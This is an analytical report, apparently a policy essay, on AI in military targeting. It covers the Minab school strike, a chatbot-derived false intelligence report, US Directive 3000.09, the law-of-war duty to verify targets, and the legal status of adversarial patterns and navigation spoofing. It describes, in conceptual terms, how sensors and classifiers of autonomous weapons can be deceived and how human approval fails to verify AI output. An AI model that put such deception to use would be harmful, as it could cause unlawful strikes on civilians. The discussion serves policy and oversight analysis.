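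However, a record of origin does not prove that a claim is true. The manifest could be forged, and a spoofed radar produces false data with a flawless record of origin. Digital signatures can reveal whether someone has altered a record, but a genuine signed record can still mislead, as signed satellite navigation messages can.

Even with a list of the documents a chatbot retrieved, a person still has to read them to check that the chatbot's answer follows from them, because the model may have combined them wrongly or added something from its training data. If the analyst retyped an answer from a commercial chatbot, the military's systems might have no record that a chatbot was used.

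Secrecy also makes it harder to trace where a report came from. Intelligence agencies hide their sources' identities to protect them, so two agencies may unknowingly rely on the same informant. A trusted office could compare the hidden identities and tell readers only whether two reports share a source. But reports from separate sources can still have the same origin, for example if an enemy feeds the same false story to two informants who have never met.

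### What is known about the Minab target

The United States struck a primary school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February. According to Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, cited in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026), the school stood less than 100 yards (91 metres) from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards and was inside the base's perimeter until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016. The military classification may therefore once have been correct. If the target record had included the date of the last observation supporting that classification, a reviewer could have seen that it was out of date.

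EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* summarises what was public by 23 October. A UN fact-finding mission concluded that an American airstrike had hit the school with two cruise missiles, and reported 157 deaths, including 123 children. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Most public information about the target data comes from people involved in the Pentagon's internal review, who spoke to Bloomberg. They said that military records still labelled the school as a Revolutionary Guards facility, and that the Maven system recommended attacking it on the first day. Specialists in preventing civilian harm had not assessed the site, which Bloomberg linked to staff cuts and decisions about the team's role.

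If these sources are right, AI helped put the school on the target list, but the error began in the records. That fits the internal finding that outdated data, not the technology, was at fault, since software can work as designed and still process a wrong record. But the sources also said that Maven had cut the work on target lists from hours to minutes, which left less time for anyone to notice the mistake.

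No published official finding confirms AI's role. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, an investigation began in March, and investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike. By 23 October, the Pentagon had neither published the results nor announced when it would.

Even the report that an analyst had noticed the change at the site may come from a single article. The Decoder credits the LA Times, while *США атаковали школу в Минабе из-за ошибки в разведданных*, from the Russian military television channel Zvezda, credits Bloomberg. The LA Times may have reprinted Bloomberg's article, as newspapers often do.

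### Approval without verification

David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision to strike the school. Even if he is right, that does not show that anyone checked what the building was. On 16 September, two days before CNN published its story about the ship, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions that involve AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

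The ship incident supports this argument. The analyst accepted the chatbot's answer, and commanders then accepted the analyst's report. Automation bias may have influenced the analyst, but the commanders did not know that AI was involved and believed they were trusting a person's work. Each approval made the claim look better supported, although apparently nobody had compared it with the manifest.

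The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*, a summary of Bloomberg reporting from the week after the hearing, gives the Pentagon's position. Officials stressed that Maven does not select or remove targets independently and that human commanders decide on strikes. Their statement was not a direct reply to the witnesses, and it does not answer the main objection, because a commander can decide on a strike without having verified the target.

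The military's changes to its procedures are a better answer. Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and the software company Palantir have made dozens of changes to Maven since the Minab strike. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is in military or civilian use. The military has also added more open-source intelligence and strengthened its reviews of planned targets.

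These checks are most useful when they use new information. If the software only rereads the database that produced the target, its agreement proves little, but a recent photograph of children in a playground could expose the error. Maven still cannot correct the official databases by itself, so a warning helps only if someone updates the record or removes the target in time.

Verification also takes people. Suppose an analyst needs two hours to check one target against a source outside the database. Checking the roughly 1,000 targets that Maven suggested on the first day of the Iran campaign would take 2,000 hours, or 250 eight-hour shifts. A large military could staff those shifts if it planned ahead. Many targets on a first-day list are probably known well in advance, but targets that appear during the fighting leave less time for checking.

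The military is trying to adopt AI faster. Officials argue that the United States must not fall behind in case it has to fight China. A Pentagon strategy from January aims to give AI models to three million civilian and military staff, including those who do classified work. If 1 per cent of them relied on AI for one factual claim a day, and 1 in 1,000 of those claims was false and went unnoticed, there would be 30 unnoticed false claims a day.

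CNN's sources said that similar errors had happened before and that the armed forces have no standard joint guidelines for catching AI mistakes when they identify and select targets. Officials also told CNN that different parts of the government use different tools and safety standards. The senators want standards strict enough to ensure that no circulated intelligence report contains an AI-generated error, which no review process can guarantee. A rule requiring each report to disclose its use of AI and name the person who checked the original documents would be easier to enforce, and would have given the commanders a reason to question the report before any aircraft took off.

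## The US directive on autonomous weapons and the duty to verify targets

Armed forces can make independent confirmation a standing requirement, so that it doesn't depend on someone having doubts. The main American rule on autonomous weapons, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), treats deception as a foreseeable cause of failure. But it does not require a second, independent source before a weapon fires. The law of war comes closer to such a requirement, since it imposes a duty to do everything feasible to verify a target.

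### What the directive requires

The directive's glossary lists jamming, spoofing and decoys among the causes of a weapon's "failure", alongside software errors and human mistakes, so every requirement to minimise failures also covers deception. But minimising failures only means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still carrying out the mission. The directive gives no number for those levels, and leaves the Pentagon's research chief to oversee the setting of minimum standards.

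The armed services must test each weapon in realistic conditions against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". If the weapon uses AI, they must also design it to withstand adversarial attacks and spoofing. Testers must confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the software with new data, which matters because an enemy will keep inventing new countermeasures. After the weapon enters service, its owners must watch for changes that call for more testing.

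A weapon must also complete its engagements within a time and an area that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator. This is the closest the directive comes to requiring confirmation, but spoofing can prevent the rule from taking effect. A drone uses its own estimate of its position to check whether it is inside the permitted area. If false satellite signals have led it across a border, it may calculate that it is still inside and continue the engagement without seeking operator input.

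A time limit is harder to defeat, provided the weapon keeps time with its own clock and doesn't reset it from the spoofed signals. Ignoring wind, it also limits how far the weapon can stray:

greatest distance from launch = speed × time allowed

A drone that flies at 180 kilometres an hour and must stop after 30 minutes cannot get more than 90 kilometres from its launch site, even if its receiver gives a false position. A time limit restricts a drone's range much less if the drone needs several hours to reach a distant oil port.

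Finally, the design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The phrase has never had a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The controls must show the system's status, which helps an operator notice a broken sensor. But a spoofed sensor usually appears to be working, and the directive does not require the operator to have any data from outside the weapon.

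### Weapons that skip the senior review

Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before it enters service. They check, among other things, that its design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. A modified version of an approved weapon needs a new review if the countermeasures it is likely to face differ substantially from those considered in the original approval. Because this rule covers only modified weapons, a new kind of spoofing would not by itself send an unchanged weapon back for review.

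Several kinds of weapon are exempt from this review but must still be tested. One exemption covers weapons that defend crewed bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, as long as an operator supervises them and they select only equipment as targets. A Patriot battery firing automatically at ballistic missiles seems to qualify. The exemption depends on how the armed forces intend to use the weapon, but false data can change what it hits. In 2003, Patriot batteries deployed to stop missiles shot down two friendly aircraft. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the review for other weapons in cases of urgent military need.

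Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt too, including some homing missiles that find their target only after launch. These missiles qualify if crews follow procedures that make it likely that only the chosen targets will be in view when the seeker switches on. Those procedures rely on accurate navigation. If spoofing sends the missile a few kilometres off course, its seeker may find a different vehicle of the same type that nobody selected.

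Outsiders cannot tell how strictly the reviewers treat spoofing. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a 2019 congressional finding that no weapon was known to have gone through the review since it began in 2012. In January 2023, a Pentagon official declined to tell campaigners whether any had by then.

The directive also leaves out software that is not part of a weapon system, so it probably did not apply to the Maven system's recommendation of the school in Minab or to the chatbot's report about the Chinese ship. The think tank CSIS argues in *Defining Autonomy* that the rules should apply wherever the decision to strike is made, including in software that selects targets and directs other weapons. Its proposed definition covers only software that can engage targets without further human intervention, so Maven would still fall outside it if, as the Pentagon maintains, people decide on every strike.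 However, CSIS also wants to cover any software agent whose actions can lead to a kill, which would include Maven.

On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required it to review the text every year. The deadline passed on 3 September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version. The memorandum also calls for security and reliability tests of AI systems, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring.

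Congress may write parts of the directive into law. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft that would make the existing review a legal requirement. It would also require the armed forces to record the data and logic behind each target selection, and to collect reports of failures and near misses. These records would help investigators work out afterwards whether an enemy had spoofed a sensor. The Arms Control Association's list of the draft's main requirements does not include confirming targets with a second source.

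### What the law of war requires

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, sets out the duty to verify. People who plan or decide on an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is military. They must choose weapons and methods that avoid or minimise harm to civilians, and call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. In case of doubt, other articles require them to treat a person as a civilian and to presume that a building such as a school is not in military use.

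More than 170 states have joined the treaty, including Russia, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. The United States and Iran signed but never ratified it, and Israel never signed. The International Committee of the Red Cross considers the duty to verify part of customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined. The United States accepts that it must take feasible precautions. Since 2023, the Pentagon has also instructed commanders, through its law of war manual, to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

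The duty to verify targets falls on people, so a commander cannot hand it over to a weapon. If no person will see the target again after launch, the commander has to judge beforehand whether the weapon's sensors can verify the target well enough in the conditions where it will be used.

Britain and several other states define "feasible" as what is practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. A committee that examined NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for a war crimes prosecutor called the duty high but not absolute. It thought commanders must set up an effective system for gathering intelligence and use the technical means they have to identify targets. Neither the treaty nor the committee set a minimum number of sources, so one reliable source may be enough. Two sources may still be inadequate if they rely on the same satellite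 receiver.

A commander who knows that spoofing is likely has less reason to skip verifying targets. Suppose a commander launches 1,000 drones, each able to compare the ground below with stored images before its final dive. The comparison is never wrong, but cloud prevents it 5 per cent of the time, and a drone that cannot complete it aborts. If ordinary navigation errors would send one drone to the wrong place, the check prevents one wrong strike and about 50 correct ones. If the enemy's spoofing would send 100 to the wrong place, the check prevents 100 wrong strikes and 45 correct ones. A commander might plausibly call the check impractical in the first case, but hardly in the second.

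Known spoofing also bears on the choice of weapon. If a commander has one missile that depends on satellite navigation and another that does not, using the first in an area full of false signals is hard to reconcile with the duty to minimise civilian harm. However, Article 57 requires only precautions that are feasible. A crew with 30 seconds before impact can make fewer checks than a planner with a day, even if both know that the enemy is spoofing. When no further check is possible, they still have to decide whether the evidence is enough to treat the target as military.

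### When deceiving a sensor is a lawful ruse

The treaty allows ruses, meaning acts that mislead an enemy without breaking any other rule. Its examples are camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation. Most ways of deceiving a weapon's sensors fit this description. But the treaty forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy. Perfidy means leading an enemy to believe that the law protects someone, with the intention of betraying that belief. The standard examples are pretending to surrender or to be a civilian.

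No court appears to have ruled on an adversarial pattern, but the treaty's wording suggests how the main cases would come out.

| Deception | Likely legal status |
|---|---|
| A pattern that makes a detector miss a missile launcher | Lawful ruse, like camouflage |
| A foam drone that looks armed on radar | Lawful ruse, like other decoys |
| A pattern that makes an armed lorry register as an ambulance, so that its crew can ambush the enemy | Perfidy, if the crew kills, injures or captures someone |
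| A false transponder signal that identifies a warplane as a medical aircraft | Unlawful misuse of a protective signal, even if nobody is hurt |
| A pattern that makes a bus register as a troop carrier | Not perfidy, but probably a breach of the rules that protect civilians |

The ambulance case is disputed because a pattern may fool the classifier while any person who looked would see an armed lorry. On one view, perfidy requires somebody to believe something, and software has no beliefs, so the pattern is only a ruse. On the other view, the pattern exploits a person's trust, because a commander programmed the weapon to spare ambulances in order to obey the law. The *Tallinn Manual*, a study of how international law applies to cyber operations, reports that its experts split over a similar example, in which false medical data causes a commander's pacemaker to fail. Most thought that deceiving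 a computer could count as perfidy, while a minority thought that a person had to be misled.

The majority's view fits the purpose of the rule better. If armies could freely fool autonomous weapons by imitating ambulances, designers would have good reason to stop programming the weapons to spare ambulances, and real ambulances would be in more danger. But intent is harder to prove when the deception is a computed pattern. The patterns that researchers have tested on car roofs only lower a detector's confidence that it has found anything. If such a pattern happened to make a classifier report an ambulance, the pattern's designer would not have intended that result.

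The timing of the deception also matters. If the crew of an armed lorry pass it off as a bus only to avoid an air strike, they have not yet killed anyone by perfidy. If the same disguise lets them get close enough to open fire, the case against them is much stronger. Lawyers disagree about how directly the deception must lead to the killing.

### Who answers when fire lands on civilians

When a spoofed weapon kills civilians, both the side that launched it and the side that spoofed it may bear some responsibility. An enemy's violation does not release the attacker from its own duties. If the attacker knew about the spoofing and skipped a feasible check, its state has breached the duty to verify. The commander is harder to prosecute, because the main war crime at issue, attacking civilians, requires intent, which a deceived commander usually lacks. A state may therefore owe compensation even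 when no individual is guilty of a crime.

The defender's legal duties depend on how much control it has over where the weapon lands. Ukraine's Lima system pushes missiles away from their targets without choosing exactly where they come down. This is a lawful defence, similar to shooting down a missile and letting the wreckage fall. But the treaty requires armed forces to take constant care to spare civilians, so operators who can push a missile towards either fields or a town should choose the fields. If a spoofer could steer a captured drone to a particular building, the operator would in effect be carrying out an attack and would have to follow the same rules as someone who had launched the drone. The White Sands test suggests that such precise steering is difficult, which makes most real cases more like deflection.

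Someone who puts a pattern on a bus so that the enemy will destroy it has the weakest defence. The act is not perfidy, because the pattern removes the appearance of protection instead of creating it, but a person who means the passengers to die is using the enemy's weapon to kill them. Placing an inflatable tank beside a block of flats is less clear. The decoy is lawful, but its owner can foresee the strike and is supposed to keep such dangers away from civilians.

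Ukrainian drones that come down in the Baltic states also raise the problem of harm to countries outside the war. If Russia steers them there on purpose, it bears most of the responsibility. If they stray because Russia is using spoofing to defend its ports, Latvia could argue that Ukraine knew about the spoofing and should have fitted a navigation check or chosen a route further from the border. Neither argument is easy to prove without a record of the drone's flight.

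### Banning, testing or confirming

According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), a growing number of governments and campaign groups want to regulate or ban lethal autonomous weapons on ethical grounds. Adversarial attacks are a practical reason to do so as well. An army may put the same classifier in thousands of weapons, so a single pattern could fool them all. If 1,000 drones each have an independent 1 per cent chance of choosing a wrong target on a mission, about ten will do so each time. If instead a shared weakness misleads all of them on one mission in 100, the long-run average is the same, but all 1,000 strike wrong targets on the same mission. Designers cannot rule this out by testing, because they can only test for attacks they have thought of.

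This is a good argument for limiting where autonomous weapons operate and what they may attack. It is a weaker argument for a complete ban, because crews also fall for decoys and misread their screens, and remotely operated drones can follow false navigation signals too. A ban would also bind only the states that accept it. The case for strict limits is strongest where civilians are present and the weapon picks its own targets by appearance, because no person could then notice a mistake that only a machine would make.

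Supporters of the current US approach reply that rigorous testing and human judgement can reduce the risk enough. Human Rights Watch calls the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks, but acknowledges that it shows the Pentagon is serious about having a policy. Breaking Defense reported that advocates of the weapons welcomed the 2023 version because it clarified the process without imposing major new limits.

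Testing can establish only so much. If a weapon fails with probability *p* in each trial, then:

chance of *n* trials without a failure = (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Testers would need roughly 3,000 trials without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that the true failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, because a system that fails at that rate still has about a 5 per cent chance of getting through them all. Even then, the result holds only for the countermeasures they tried, and an enemy will look for one they missed. For this reason, DARPA's SABER programme attacks complete machines in the field.

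The Pentagon has also been cutting the office that oversees operational testing. *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (Breaking Defense, 2026) reports that the office has lost nearly 100 civilian posts since May 2025. Some of the remaining staff now oversee more programmes, or programmes outside their expertise. They told GAO, the congressional auditors, that the armed services could use a faster purchasing route to avoid certain tests. The Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funds by two-thirds. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) covers a separate October audit, which found that AI weapons projects did not always closely follow the Pentagon's own guidelines. The audit looked at projects for recognising targets and seeing through camouflage, where deception matters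 most. The argument that testing is enough therefore depends on tests that the Pentagon may no longer have the staff to supervise properly.

Human control also has limits, as the Patriot crews and the approvals of the false ship report showed. An operator adds protection mainly by having information the weapon lacks.

A rule that every weapon must obtain independent confirmation would address that weakness, but it could leave defenders unable to stop fast threats. Suppose a missile travels at 1 kilometre a second, and a battery must launch its interceptor at least 20 seconds before impact. If the radar detects the missile 60 kilometres away, a confirmation that takes 30 seconds leaves 10 seconds to spare. If the radar first detects it at 45 kilometres, the confirmation arrives 5 seconds too late. An enemy could also block the second source to keep the battery from firing. CSIS argues more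 broadly against delay, saying that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture" while Russia fields autonomous weapons in Ukraine and learns from using them. It recommends experimenting now in American exercises, which would also be a good place to test how well confirmation works under attack.

The objection about fast threats applies to only some weapons. The directive already exempts from senior review the supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles. The Pentagon could require independent confirmation for the weapons that need this review, most of which search for targets, and let the exempt defences shoot down incoming missiles without waiting for it. A drone searching for launchers can usually circle, request confirmation or turn back. The rule would still prevent some legitimate strikes when the enemy blocked confirmation.

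That rule would not have saved the Tornado, because its attackers believed they were defending themselves. A better requirement for exempt weapons would be to have the second source in place beforehand. For example, crews could be barred from putting a battery in automatic mode unless its data link and identification equipment were working. A commander could override this in an emergency, but would know what was missing.

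### What governments agreed in Geneva

On 21 November 2026, governments meeting in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to hold more talks on autonomous weapons but made no firm commitment to restrict them. They did not settle whether any future measures will be legally binding. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak outcome to opposition from large arms producers, including the United States and Russia. The convention works by consensus, so a single government can block a stricter text.

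Earlier texts from the same talks mention deception only briefly. Under guiding principles from 2019, states that develop or buy such weapons should consider safeguards, including "cyber-security against hacking or data spoofing". In 2023, the expert group recommended limits on the types of target and on the duration, area and scale of a weapon's operation. Neither text requires independent confirmation or sets a standard for how reliably a weapon must perform when an enemy is deceiving its sensors. An area limit written into a treaty would also share the flaw of the American directive's area limit, unless the weapon could check its position without relying on the signals under attack.
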